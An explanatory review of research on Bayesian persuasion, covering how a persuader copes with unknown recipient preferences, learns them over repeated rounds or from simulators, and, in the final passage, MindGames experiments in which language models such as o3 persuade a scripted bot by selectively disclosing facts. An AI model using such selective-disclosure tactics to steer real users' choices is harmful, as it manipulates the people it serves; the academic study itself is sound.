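This agrees with the general formula that Babichenko and colleagues prove. The figure is 0.37 for a prior of 0.3, 0.35 for a prior of 0.5 and 0.09 for a prior of 0.9.

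With a prior of 0.3, the prosecutor can keep his regret to 1/*e* or less by choosing at random what share of the defendants to implicate. He draws a share *s* between 1/*e* (about 37%) and 100%, with probability density 1/*s*, so smaller shares are more likely. He then implicates all the guilty and enough of the innocent to make up that share, and the judge knows which share he drew. If the largest share she would convict is *s*\*, she convicts whenever he draws *s*\* or less, and his average conviction rate is *s*\* − 1/*e*. He could have achieved a rate of *s*\* if he had known her limit, so his regret is 1/*e* for every judge who would convict at least 37% of the defendants, and lower for stricter judges.

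The table gives conviction rates for a prior of 0.3. The last row gives the largest regret over all thresholds, including those between the values listed.

| Judge's true threshold | Threshold known | Aims at 0.5 | Aims at 0.6 | Reveals the whole truth | Least-regret policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 63% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 23% |
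| 0.6 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Largest regret | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Despite this guarantee, the prosecutor would win more convictions by telling the whole truth than by following the least-regret policy whenever the threshold is above about 0.45. The policy does best with judges who are easy to convince, because he could lose the most convictions with them. If he has good reason to think the judge is strict, he should use that knowledge instead of minimising regret over every threshold.

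### How much it helps to know what the recipient prefers

The prosecutor in this calculation knows that the judge would rather convict the guilty than the innocent. Without this knowledge, his smallest worst-case regret would be 0.5, as Babichenko and colleagues prove for any problem with two states and two actions. Knowing the direction of her preference lowers it to 0.37 or less. This kind of knowledge makes a far bigger difference when there are many possible states.

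Suppose an employer wants a worker to accept a transfer before she knows where she will go. The destination is equally likely to be any of 10,000 towns. Her family lives in one of them, and she would love to move there. She refuses any offer that carries a real risk of sending her to one of 100 towns she can't stand, and she mildly dislikes the rest. An employer who knows all this can get her to accept 99% of the time by telling her only whether the town is one of the 100. When it isn't, the chance of joining her family is just enough to persuade her.

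An employer who doesn't know which town is her family's and which ones she can't stand has no good message. If he narrows the possibilities to a few towns, her family's is probably not among them, and if he leaves many open, they probably include one she can't stand. Babichenko and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that, with *n* states and no knowledge of the recipient's utility function, the smallest worst-case regret is at least 1 − 2/√*n*, which is 0.98 for 10,000 states. They also show that it never exceeds 1 − 1/(4*n*²), but this guarantees almost nothing when *n* is large.

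If the employer knows how she ranks the towns, the regret falls back to at most 1/*e*, however many towns there are. Like the prosecutor, he draws a share at random, then tells her whether the town is in that top share of her list. There is a largest top share she would accept, and she also accepts any smaller one, so the arithmetic is the same as before. The exact formula is the same too, except that *p* is now the prior probability of her favourite town. A ranking of 10,000 towns is a lot to know about someone, but if a product varies only in quality, the seller needs to know only that buyers prefer better to worse.

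Products usually vary in more than one way. A car buyer may want more speed and more comfort, and the seller may not know how much of one she would give up for the other. If the qualities vary independently, the seller can limit his report to whether the car is above the median on every quality. With *k* qualities, 1/2^*k* of the cars are. If this report persuades her, he sells at least that share. If it doesn't, even a seller who knew her tastes would do best to give up on selling the cars that are below the median on every quality, which make up another 1/2^*k*. His regret is therefore at most 1 − 1/2^*k*, or 0.75 for two qualities and 0.97 for five.

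If faster cars are always less comfortable, a seller who knows only that the buyer likes both speed and comfort can't tell which car the buyer prefers. Babichenko and colleagues show that in such cases the regret can approach 1 with only two qualities, as the number of levels of each grows. A persuader who knows what people like, but not how they trade one good thing off against another, may know very little about which of the available options they prefer.

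Even a full ranking does not guarantee a fixed fraction of what an informed persuader would win. The best fraction that a persuader can guarantee is

1 / (1 + ln(1/*p*))

which is 45% for a prior of 0.3, 18% for a prior of 0.01 and 13% for a prior of 0.001. It falls towards zero as the recipient's favourite state becomes less likely. Regret has a fixed limit because a persuader who wins nothing has little to regret when there was little to win. With a prior of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.5, a fully informed prosecutor would win 2% of his cases. The least-regret policy wins none, because it never raises the judge's belief above 0.03, but this adds only 0.02 to his regret.

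### When a tiny doubt is expensive

So far the persuader has known very little about the recipient's utility function. In *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) show that a persuader usually does almost as well knowing it almost exactly as knowing it perfectly, but not always. In their example, a job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified. She influences what the recruiter learns by suggesting whom to ask for references. He can reject her or offer her a short-term or long-term contract.

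| | Reject | Short-term contract | Long-term contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's utility if she is unqualified | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Recruiter's utility if she is qualified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.84, give or take a tiny amount |
| Candidate's utility | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

Suppose the recruiter values both contracts at exactly 0.84 when the candidate is qualified. She then does best to let the references reveal the truth. Half the time he learns that she is qualified, which leaves him indifferent between the contracts. The standard model assumes that someone who is indifferent does what the persuader wants, so he offers the long-term contract, and her expected payoff is 0.5.

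If the long-term contract is worth 0.8399 to him instead, he won't offer it whatever he believes about her. The best she can get is a short-term contract, which he offers if he thinks she has at least a 75% chance of being qualified. She can bring him to that belief two-thirds of the time, so her expected payoff is 0.067. Any uncertainty about his utility, however small, cuts the payoff she can guarantee from 0.5 to 0.067.

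In the same example, worst-case utility and regret favour different choices. A candidate who maximises her worst-case utility prepares for a recruiter who will never offer the long-term contract, and chooses references that leave him either 75% sure that she is qualified or certain that she is not. If he would have offered the long-term contract to someone he knew was qualified, she gets over 0.4 less utility than she could have. A candidate whose references reveal the truth gets 0.05 from a recruiter who offers only short-term contracts, compared with a possible 0.067, so her largest regret is about 0.02.

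Gradwohl and colleagues consider four ways in which a persuasion problem could be robust to small doubts about the recipient:

- An outside analyst who knows the recipient's utilities almost exactly can predict the persuader's payoff almost exactly.
- A persuader that knows them almost exactly, and maximises its worst-case utility, gets almost the full-information payoff.
- A persuader that knows them almost exactly, and minimises its largest regret, also gets almost the full-information payoff.
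- The persuader can get almost the same payoff even if an indifferent recipient always does what the persuader likes least.

They prove that in any problem with finitely many states and actions, either all four of these hold or none does. All four hold when the persuader has a best policy that still works after a small adjustment. For each belief the policy produces, there must be a nearby belief at which the recipient clearly prefers the action the persuader is counting on. (The exact condition makes an allowance for actions that the recipient values identically in every state.) The prosecutor's policy meets this condition because the judge, who is indifferent at a belief of 0.5, clearly prefers to convict at 0.51. The candidate's policy does not, because no belief makes the recruiter clearly prefer the long-term contract.

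Persuasion problems are generically not fragile, meaning that if someone picked the recipient's utilities at random from a continuous range, the chance of a fragile problem would be zero. Gradwohl and colleagues prove this by combining their equivalence with earlier work by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, who had proved the same result for ties.

But real utilities aren't drawn at random, and Gradwohl and colleagues describe two fragile cases that could easily arise. In the first, an official whose superiors punish wrongful approvals but ignore wrongful refusals may approve an application only when certain that the applicant is competent. In the second, a venture capital fund can buy shares in a company, lend it money, or do half of each. Evidence that makes the fund indifferent between shares and a loan makes it indifferent among all three options, and the mixture is never its clear favourite.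 If the entrepreneur wants the mixture, she depends on the fund breaking a tie in her favour.

The result also covers only small enough errors, and no single size is small enough for every problem. Suppose the recruiter values the long-term contract at 0.841 when the candidate is qualified. The problem now counts as robust, but if the persuader's estimate of that number is off by 0.002, the recruiter could still be one who never offers the contract. The prosecutor can tolerate larger errors, though his losses also grow quickly. If he knows the judge's threshold to within 0.01 of 0.5, he can aim at 0.51 and win at most 2.4 percentage points less than with full knowledge. If he knows it only to within 0.1, he can aim at 0.6, but he may win 25 points less.

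A persuader also has to know that it might be wrong. Gradwohl and colleagues' persuaders know the range in which the recipient's utilities lie and choose a policy with that range in mind. A prosecutor who is certain that the threshold is 0.5 and designs his investigation for exactly that figure wins no convictions if the threshold is really 0.501.

### Recipients who do not choose optimally

A persuader who knows the recipient's utility function can still be wrong about what the recipient will do, because the recipient may not choose the option with the highest expected utility. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, study recipients who settle for an option nearly as good as the best. If the judge will accept slightly less expected utility, the prosecutor's usual policy could fail completely, because a judge who puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 can acquit everyone without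 losing any expected utility.

As a remedy, Chen and Lin have the persuader, with a small probability, drop its planned message and recommend whatever is best for the recipient. If the prosecutor does this in 10% of cases, he still implicates all 30 guilty defendants, but only 27 innocent ones instead of 30. A report of guilt now raises the judge's belief to about 0.53, at which acquitting would give her 0.05 less expected utility than convicting. If she is never willing to give up that much, he wins 57 convictions instead of 60.

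They prove that this method works under two assumptions. In every state of the world, one action must be strictly best for the recipient, and every action must be strictly best in some state. With all utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, even a recipient who errs in the way that hurts the persuader most reduces its payoff by no more than

γ / (μ × Δ) + δ

where γ is the most expected utility that the recipient will normally give up, δ is the chance that she gives up more, μ is the prior probability of the least likely state, and Δ is the smallest margin by which the best action beats the others in any state. The same expression limits how much the persuader can gain if her errors happen to suit it.

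For the judge, Δ is 1 and μ is 0.3. If she will give up at most 0.03, the formula limits the prosecutor's loss to 10 percentage points. A direct calculation gives a loss of less than 2 points, because he only has to raise her belief to just above 0.515. The formula is less useful when there are many states. With 100 equally likely states, μ is 0.01, and the limit is above 100% whenever γ is above 0.01.

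The same formula applies to small errors in the persuader's estimates of the recipient's utilities. If each estimate is off by at most 0.01, the action the recipient likes best has an estimated utility within 0.02 of the highest. For the prosecutor, this limits the loss to about 7 percentage points. Unlike the generic result, the formula can be used to calculate how much error the persuader can tolerate, but its assumptions exclude more cases. They rule out the job candidate's problem, because the long-term contract is not strictly best in either state, and any option that makes sense only when the recipient is unsure, such as asking for a second opinion.

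Chen and Lin's model also covers people whose beliefs are slightly off, and people who choose better options more often but not always. The persuader can lose a lot from the second kind of error. Suppose a judge picks the better verdict 73% of the time when it is better by 0.1, and more reliably when the difference is larger. If the prosecutor aims to raise her belief in guilt to 0.5, her verdict on the defendants he implicates is a coin toss, and he wins 30% of his cases. If he aims for about 0.62, he wins 44%. That is still 16 points less than he would win if she always picked the better verdict, and he loses another 14 if he ignores her errors.

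All these recipients still care about expected utility, even if they pursue it imperfectly. Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink (2022), in *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents*, consider people who evaluate uncertain prospects differently. For example, a customer who dislikes not knowing how long she will queue might judge a wait by its average plus half its standard deviation, a measure of spread. A guaranteed 10-minute wait then counts as 10 minutes, while an even chance of no wait or a 20-minute wait counts as 15. A service provider who thinks only the average matters would expect her to respond to both the same way.

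With such recipients, the persuader may need a different kind of policy. When a recipient maximises expected utility, the persuader never needs more messages than the recipient has actions. The prosecutor needs only two, one for each verdict. Anunrojwong and colleagues give an example, put here in medical terms, in which two messages are not enough. A patient has one of four equally likely diseases, three of them treatable. She agrees to treatment only if she is at least two-thirds sure which treatable disease she has, perhaps because she will have to choose a treatment later. Her doctor wants her to agree whatever she has.

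The doctor can get her to agree at most three-eighths of the time with two messages, but every time with three. If she has a treatable disease, he names it, and if she has the untreatable one, he names one of the three treatable ones at random. She is then 75% sure that she has the disease he named. He could not always persuade a patient who maximises expected utility and would refuse if told nothing, because her expected utility from agreeing, averaged over the messages, has to equal what it was before she heard them.

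Anunrojwong and colleagues' example shows what a doctor could lose by assuming the wrong form of utility function for the recipient. If he treated her as an expected-utility maximiser choosing between two actions, he would consider only policies with two messages. He would do twice as well by telling her the whole truth, which would get her to agree three times out of four. The example does not measure what he would lose by not knowing her values, because the paper assumes that the persuader knows exactly how the recipient evaluates uncertain prospects.

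## Can a persuader learn a recipient's preferences as it goes?

A prosecutor who brings many cases before the same judge can revise his guess about her threshold as he goes. He can try an investigation, watch her verdict and adjust the next investigation.

Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge's threshold for convicting is 0.57, but the prosecutor knows only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.8. He designs an investigation whose reports of guilt raise her belief to 0.6, the middle of the range, and waits for one. If she then convicts, her threshold is at most 0.6, and if she acquits, it is higher. Either way he has halved the range, and he can continue this binary search on the half that is left.

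| Trial | Range he starts with | Belief he aims at | Verdict | Range he ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.60 | Convicts | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.50 | Acquits | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.55 | Acquits | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.575 | Convicts | 0.55 to 0.575 |

He learns nothing from the cases where his investigation clears the defendant, because she always acquits in those cases. The four trials therefore take about seven cases on average. He wins two convictions in that time, roughly two fewer than if he had known her threshold from the start. If he then aims at 0.575 in every case, he loses only about one conviction in 220 compared with the best he could do.

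He could keep searching by aiming at 0.5625. If she convicts, he gains about 1.2 convictions in every 100 later cases. If she acquits, he loses a conviction he would have won by aiming at 0.575. When both verdicts are equally likely, the test is worthwhile only if he expects at least about 80 more cases. Every persuader that learns as it goes has to balance finding out more against using what it already knows.

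### What the persuader does not know at the start

Economists and computer scientists call this problem online persuasion, where "online" means the persuader learns while persuading. They measure success by total regret over *T* rounds and look for methods that make it grow more slowly than *T*, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Their results differ mainly in what the persuader already knows.

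In *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021) study a persuader that knows the recipient's utility function but not the prior. Their example is a platform that recommends videos from a new channel before it knows how good the channel usually is. The method keeps a set of priors that fit the cases seen so far and picks a signal policy that works under all of them.

Suppose the prosecutor knows that the judge's threshold is 0.5, but only that between 25% and 35% of defendants are guilty. To be safe, he plans for 25%, which lets him implicate a third of the innocent. If the true figure is 30%, he wins 53 convictions in 100 cases, instead of the 60 he would win if he knew that figure. Once he has seen enough cases to narrow the range to 29–31%, he wins almost 59.

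His loss per case is roughly proportional to the width of the range, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t* after *t* cases, as the error in any sample average does. His total loss over *T* cases is then proportional to 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√*T*, which is about 2√*T*. Zu and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, the total regret of their method is of order √(*T* log *T*). They also prove that no method whose recommendations the recipient should always follow can do better than order √*T*.

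Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue*, assume that the persuader knows neither the prior nor the recipient's utility function. After each round it sees only the true state and what the recipient did. Their method works because the persuader doesn't need to learn the two unknowns separately. For example, a prosecutor who implicates all the guilty can search for the largest share of the innocent he can add before the judge stops convicting. That share is 43% if the prior probability of guilt is 0.3 and her threshold for convicting is 0.5, but also if the prior is 0.2 and her threshold is about 0.37, so he can find it without knowing which pair is correct.

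Bacchiocchi and colleagues warn against estimating the prior and the utilities separately and then multiplying them. Even a tiny error could make the persuader miss an action that the recipient takes only at one exact belief, like the recruiter who offered a long-term contract only to someone he was certain was qualified. Their method first finds the exact boundaries at which the recipient switches actions, then chooses a policy and improves it only as its estimate of the prior improves.

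Its total regret is of order √*T*, but the multiplier grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. One factor in it is 6 for two states and two actions, and 184,756 for ten of each. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that no method can avoid exponential growth. In the cases they construct for the proof, the recipient will take the action the persuader wants only at one particular belief. That belief could be any of an exponentially large number, so the persuader has to try them one by one.

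### When the recipient has other sources

In all these models, the recipient learns about the state only from the persuader. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) drops that assumption. Its persuader knows the prior and the recipient's utility function, but the recipient also learns from an outside source that the persuader can't see, such as a review site that customers read before they buy.

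Suppose the judge, who convicts if her belief in guilt reaches 0.5, also reads the newspapers. Coverage is hostile to 80% of guilty defendants and 20% of innocent ones, and friendly to the rest. If the prosecutor's evidence brings her belief to 0.5, hostile coverage raises it to 0.8 and friendly coverage lowers it to 0.2. A prosecutor who ignores the newspapers and aims for a belief of 0.5 wins only 30 convictions in 100 cases, because she convicts half of the 60 defendants he implicates. If he knew about the coverage, he could win 43. He would bring her belief to 0.2 in five-sixths of cases, and she would convict in those cases if the coverage was hostile. In the rest, he would raise her belief to 0.8, and she would convict whatever the coverage.

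He can learn this from her verdicts. As he raises the belief he aims at, her conviction rate jumps at 0.2 and again at 0.8. The position of each jump shows where one kind of coverage starts or stops affecting her verdicts, and its size, measured separately for guilty and innocent defendants, shows how often that coverage appears. Vurankaya and Topcu's method finds these jumps by repeated binary search. Each step takes many cases, because a single verdict depends on what the judge happened to read. Total regret is of order *T*^(3/4), so he learns more slowly than in the other models. The number of trial rounds stays manageable as the problem grows, but computing the final policy can take exponential time.

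### When the recipient keeps changing

A persuader may also face a different recipient each time. *Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2020) started this line of research. Its persuader knows the prior and the utility function of every type of recipient it might meet, but not which type comes next. The guarantee holds for any sequence of types, including one that an opponent picked in advance to thwart the persuader.

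Suppose judges come in two types, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that, out of infinitely many possible investigations, the persuader needs to consider only a finite list, built from the beliefs at which some type changes its action. In this example the list has three options: aim at 0.5, aim at 0.6, or reveal the whole truth. The prosecutor keeps a running score for each option and uses the higher-scoring ones more often. If he learns the judge's type after each case, he can work out how well every option would have done. If he sees only her verdict, he learns less, because a conviction when he aimed at 0.6 could have come from either type.

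Low regret is a weaker guarantee in this model, because regret compares the persuader with the best single policy it could have used throughout, not with a persuader that knew each recipient's preferences. If half the judges have each threshold, the best single policy is to aim at 0.6, which wins 50 convictions in 100 cases. A prosecutor who knew each judge's threshold would win 55. A learner can therefore reduce its regret to zero and still do worse than a persuader that knew each recipient's preferences.

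Computation can also be a barrier. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can guarantee low regret here unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Even a persuader that knew how common each type was would find it hard to compute a nearly optimal policy when there are many types.

When the persuader sees only actions, their method has total regret of order *T*^(4/5). *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to order √*T*, the best possible rate.

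### What the rates mean in practice

The table gives the size of each rate after 100 and 10,000 rounds. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a total regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds is an average loss of 0.01 per round. The figures omit constants in every row and logarithms in every row except the first.

| Source | What the persuader does not know | Order of total regret | After 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
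|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zu and colleagues | The prior | √(*T* log *T*) | 21 | 303 |
| Bacchiocchi and colleagues | The prior and the recipient's utility function | √*T* | 10 | 100 |
| Vurankaya and Topcu | The recipient's outside source | *T*^(3/4) | 32 | 1,000 |
| Castiglioni and colleagues, seeing only actions | Which known type comes next | *T*^(4/5) | 40 | 1,585 |
| Bernasconi and colleagues, seeing only actions | Which known type comes next | √*T* | 10 | 100 |

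Readers can't use the table to rank the methods, because the missing constants can be larger than the differences between the rows. The rates do show how quickly each persuader improves. With 100 times as many rounds, the average loss per round falls to a tenth of its earlier value if regret is of order √*T*, but only to about a third if it is of order *T*^(3/4).

Bernasconi and colleagues give regret limits with full constants for a general learning problem, which they then apply to persuasion. With *D* possible types, total regret over *T* rounds is at most √(*DT*) if the learner finds out afterwards which type it faced, and at most 16*D*^(3/2)√(*T* log *T*) if it sees only how well it did. For two types and 10,000 rounds, the first limit is 141 and the second is about 13,700, which is more than the learner could lose. The second limit falls below the largest possible loss only after about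 20,000 rounds.

Vurankaya and Topcu's bound also includes a factor that depends on the problem. For the judge who reads the newspapers, it is about 7.6, so the guarantee allows a loss of 7,600 in 10,000 cases, before counting any hidden constants. This is a worst-case limit, and a persuader may do much better. The binary search on the judge's threshold, for example, lost about two convictions. But even if regret provably grows slowly, a persuader may not learn quickly enough to be useful in the number of conversations it is likely to have with one person.

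### Practising on a simulated recipient

A persuader that can rehearse does not have to bear the consequences of its failed attempts. In *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation*, Harris, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) give the persuader a simulator, a response model that shows how this particular recipient would respond to a given policy and message. The persuader can query it a fixed number of times before it has to commit to a policy. They suggest that the simulator could represent a focus group, an experiment on a small share of users or a machine learning model.

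The recipient has two options, such as buying or not buying, and Harris and colleagues assume that the possible types can be ordered from most to least sceptical. If one type would buy after a message, so would every less sceptical type. Each question therefore splits the types at some point in the order, and the persuader can narrow them down by repeated halving. With *K* questions it can tell apart up to 2^*K* groups of types.

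One of their examples, put in terms of a sale, has five types of recipient, who differ in how likely they think the product is to be good. Each buys if she thinks the chance is at least 0.5.

| Initial belief that the product is good | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recipients | 20% | 1% | 39% | 20% | 20% |

Each type's belief is accurate for the recipients who hold it. A seller who asks no questions does best with a message just strong enough to persuade recipients whose initial belief is 0.2. This message doesn't persuade the most sceptical fifth, and it makes a sale 40% of the time. Asking one question that separates the top three types from the bottom two raises this to 48%. A second question raises it to 56%, within 0.2 percentage points of the rate if the seller knew each recipient's exact type. The only types the seller still can't tell apart are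 those at 0.4 and 0.3, and so few recipients are at 0.4 that confusing the two barely reduces sales.

The question that would help most on its own is sometimes the wrong one to ask first. With four types and two questions, the persuader should always start by separating the top two types from the bottom two, because the second question can then identify the type exactly. In Harris and colleagues' method, the persuader therefore plans all the possible questions together before asking any.

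The persuader can also cope with an imperfect simulator. Suppose the population is ranked by scepticism, and at most a fraction δ of it lies between the simulated recipient and the real one, except with probability γ, when the gap is larger. The persuader then treats the recipient as somewhat more sceptical than the simulated one, just as an uncertain prosecutor aims above his best guess. It keeps at least about 1 − γ of the payoff it would get with a perfect simulator, minus an amount proportional to δ.

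The method relies heavily on ordering the types. With three or more actions, a single question can split the types in more complicated ways, and the efficient method no longer works. If the simulator answers more general questions about which group the recipient belongs to, finding the best questions is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

Real simulators may also mispredict people in ways that a small random error does not capture. For example, a program that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility would poorly simulate someone who doesn't. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) uses cognitive models to help a language model simulate human decisions more accurately.

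### Choosing arguments by what the other side values

Programs that argue, like Sycara's mediator, get more information than a judge's verdict would give them, because the other side gives reasons. *Choosing persuasive arguments for action* (Black and Atkinson, 2011) describes two software agents that have to agree on how to reach a shared goal. Each argument names an action, the goal it would achieve and a value it would promote or harm. Each agent has its own ranking of the values, and one argument can defeat another by appealing to a value the agent ranks higher.

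Imagine two colleagues deciding how to travel to a conference. One wants to take the train because it produces lower emissions. She thinks her colleague cares more about money, so she tells him the train is cheaper. He agrees, and they take the train for different reasons, without her having to change his values.

To choose her argument, the persuader gives each value a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly she believes it is the recipient's "winning value", and picks an argument that appeals to the value with the highest number. The winning value is the one that an argument for some action appeals to, when that argument survives every objection he accepts. It may not be the value he ranks first. He might care most about safety, but if the train and the plane are equally safe, no argument about safety favours either, and cost could decide the choice. Like the prosecutor, she needs to know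 only the part of his preferences that decides this choice.

Black and Atkinson suggest several ways to set the initial numbers. The agent can give every value 0.5, use what it learned in earlier conversations or, if the two sides are likely to think alike, assume that the other side shares its ranking. They also describe how an agent can build up its model of the other side's preferences.

A wrong guess matters less here than in court. If the appeal to cost fails, the first colleague can try comfort next, because the rules of the dialogue forbid her only from repeating an argument. The danger is that the second colleague makes a case for flying that she finds acceptable before she finds the argument that would have persuaded him. She would then agree to fly, because Black and Atkinson's agents always agree to an acceptable proposal if there is one. If there isn't, they argue for an action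 they like, or failing that, against one they don't. If they can do none of these, they end the conversation.

Black and Atkinson assume that the agents do not mislead each other and will reach agreement wherever they can, so an agent can reasonably treat the other's arguments as evidence of what the other values. Such an agent would misjudge a car buyer who pretends to care only about price in the hope of a discount.

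### Recipients who make mistakes or change their minds

In his binary search, the prosecutor treats every verdict as proof, so one mistaken verdict can mislead him permanently. Some mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose the judge, whose threshold is 0.57, acquits by mistake when he first aims at 0.6. He concludes that her threshold is above 0.6, and the rest of his search brings him down towards 0.6. He ends up winning about 50 convictions in 100 cases instead of almost 53. But if she convicts by mistake when he aims at 0.5, he concludes that her threshold is at most 0.5. He then settles on 0.5 and, unless she makes the same mistake again, wins no convictions until he reconsiders that conclusion.

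He can guard against her inconsistency by repeating each trial. If she follows her threshold only 73% of the time, the majority of 15 verdicts will match it about 97% of the time. But each trial takes 15 reports of guilt instead of one. She may waver more when he aims close to her threshold, so the trials that matter most for his final choice may need even more repetitions.

Her threshold may also move. If it rises from 0.57 to 0.6 while he is aiming at 0.575, his next report of guilt fails and he knows that something has changed. If it falls to 0.5, his reports all keep working, so he won't notice that he is winning about 52 convictions when he could win 60 unless he tests a lower target in some cases. A persuader that stops experimenting once it finds something that works can miss that its audience has become easier to persuade.

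Many decisions, such as whether to have an operation or sell a house, come up only once or twice in a lifetime. A persuader then can't learn from the same person's earlier choices and has to learn from other people's choices instead. This helps if those people are similar, but the persuader mostly learns how common each kind of recipient is. A prosecutor who has learned that half of all judges have a threshold of 0.5 and half have a threshold of 0.6 still doesn't know which kind he is facing.

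### Recipients who hide their preferences

A recipient who realises that a persuader is learning from her choices may have a reason to change them. Zu and colleagues assume that each recipient considers only the current round, which suits a platform with a constant stream of users. The assumption is less suitable for a judge who expects to see the same prosecutor for years, because she may also consider how her choices will affect the prosecutor's later attempts to persuade her.

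Suppose her threshold is 0.5, and the prosecutor again starts with a range of 0.4 to 0.8. If she answers honestly, he will soon aim at almost exactly 0.5, and she will get about 70 of every 100 verdicts right. She can instead pretend to be stricter and acquit when he aims at 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.775. Each of these acquittals is more likely than not to be wrong, and together they leave her with 1.65 fewer correct verdicts on average. The prosecutor then gives up and aims at 0.8. He implicates only 7 or 8 innocent defendants in every 100 cases, so she gets more than 92 verdicts right. She makes up for the verdicts she lost by pretending within about eight cases.

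If the prosecutor suspects this, an acquittal no longer proves her threshold is high. He may keep testing lower targets, hoping she will tire of acquitting people she thinks are guilty. The guarantees of order √*T* do not cover this case, because they assume the recipient always takes the action best for her in the current round.

A customer has less reason to pretend when she is one of thousands. If she turns down a good offer to make the seller think buyers are hard to convince, she alone loses the offer, while later customers get nearly all the benefit. Concealment is therefore less of a problem for a persuader that learns from many people than for one that studies a single person over a long period. A simulated recipient has no reason to hide its preferences, but a person may hold back if she knows her behaviour will be used to build the simulator.

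The persuader could also ask recipients what type they are, in a way that makes honesty safe. In *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022), the persuader commits to a menu with one signal policy for each type before asking the recipient to report hers. She can therefore see what each answer would get her, and the persuader can't use her answer to design a worse policy for her. Bernasconi and colleagues show that with such menus a persuader can keep its total regret to order √*T* without the impractical amount of computation the problem otherwise requires.

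But the persuader has to give something up to get honest answers. Suppose the prosecutor offers judges a choice between an investigation that aims at 0.5 and one that aims at 0.6. A judge with a threshold of 0.5 will choose the second, because it leads to 80 correct verdicts in 100 instead of 70. To get her to reveal her threshold, he would have to offer her an investigation that is just as accurate, and he would then win only 50 convictions from her. He could have won the same 50 by aiming at 0.6 for every judge, without asking about thresholds.

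## Do language models work out what a person knows and wants before persuading them?

A language model can ask the person it is talking to what she prefers, whereas the prosecutor had to work out preferences from a series of verdicts. MindGames tests whether models ask. In this game, a persuader promotes one of three policy proposals by disclosing some facts and withholding others. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* introduced the game in July 2025 and tried it on OpenAI's o1-preview and four other models. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) followed with three experiments on o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Both o1-preview and o3 are reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer.

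### How MindGames works

There are three proposals, and each one raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three attributes, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and the recipient knows five. The recipient likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute. A proposal gains a point for every effect that fits her preferences and loses one for every effect that goes against them, and she picks the proposal with the most points.

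A program generated the games so that the recipient starts out preferring one of two rivals to the persuader's favourite proposal. She would switch to the other rival if she learned all four missing facts, and she picks the persuader's favourite only if she learns the right two.

In Moore and colleagues' example, the proposals are about AI policy, and the recipient likes safety, fast development and public trust. The persuader wants proposal A. The example works only if C starts exactly one point ahead of A and B. The table shows points relative to C's starting score.

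| What the recipient has learned | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | −1 | −1 | 0 | C |
| A speeds up development, and C reduces safety | 0 | −1 | −1 | A |
| Also that B speeds up development and raises trust | 0 | 1 | −1 | B |

Either of the first two facts on its own would only produce a tie.

A persuader could also win by luck. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two ruin the attempt, and the recipient already knows the other five. If the persuader picks *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of winning is

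(7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then hitting both necessary ones. The product peaks at 7.5%, when *n* = 6. Moore and colleagues used a higher benchmark of 10% in Experiment 1, and used 7.5% in the other two.

The game has two versions. In the revealed version, the persuader can see what the recipient values and which facts she already has. In the hidden version, it has to find this out by talking to her.

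### A recipient that only facts can move

In Experiment 1 the recipient was a bot that followed the scoring rule exactly. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, classified each message as disclosing facts or asking what the bot knew or valued, and the bot sent a scripted reply. The bot answered questions truthfully, never volunteered anything, and believed every fact it received. When proposals tied, it kept the one it had preferred first. Only new facts could change its choice, so a persuader in the hidden version had to ask the right questions and then use the answers. Moore and colleagues take above-chance success in that version to show a planning theory of mind.

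The model o3 played about 200 games in each version. The comparison group was 124 people who had played the same game for the 2025 paper.

| Persuader | Bot persuaded | Questions per game | Disclosures per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, hidden | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| People, hidden | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| o3, revealed | 65% | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| People, revealed | 22% | 3.4 | 2.4 |

o3 did no better than chance when the bot's knowledge and values were hidden, but outperformed people by a factor of three when it was given this information. People did no better with the information than without it, which suggests that they struggled with the arithmetic of combining it.

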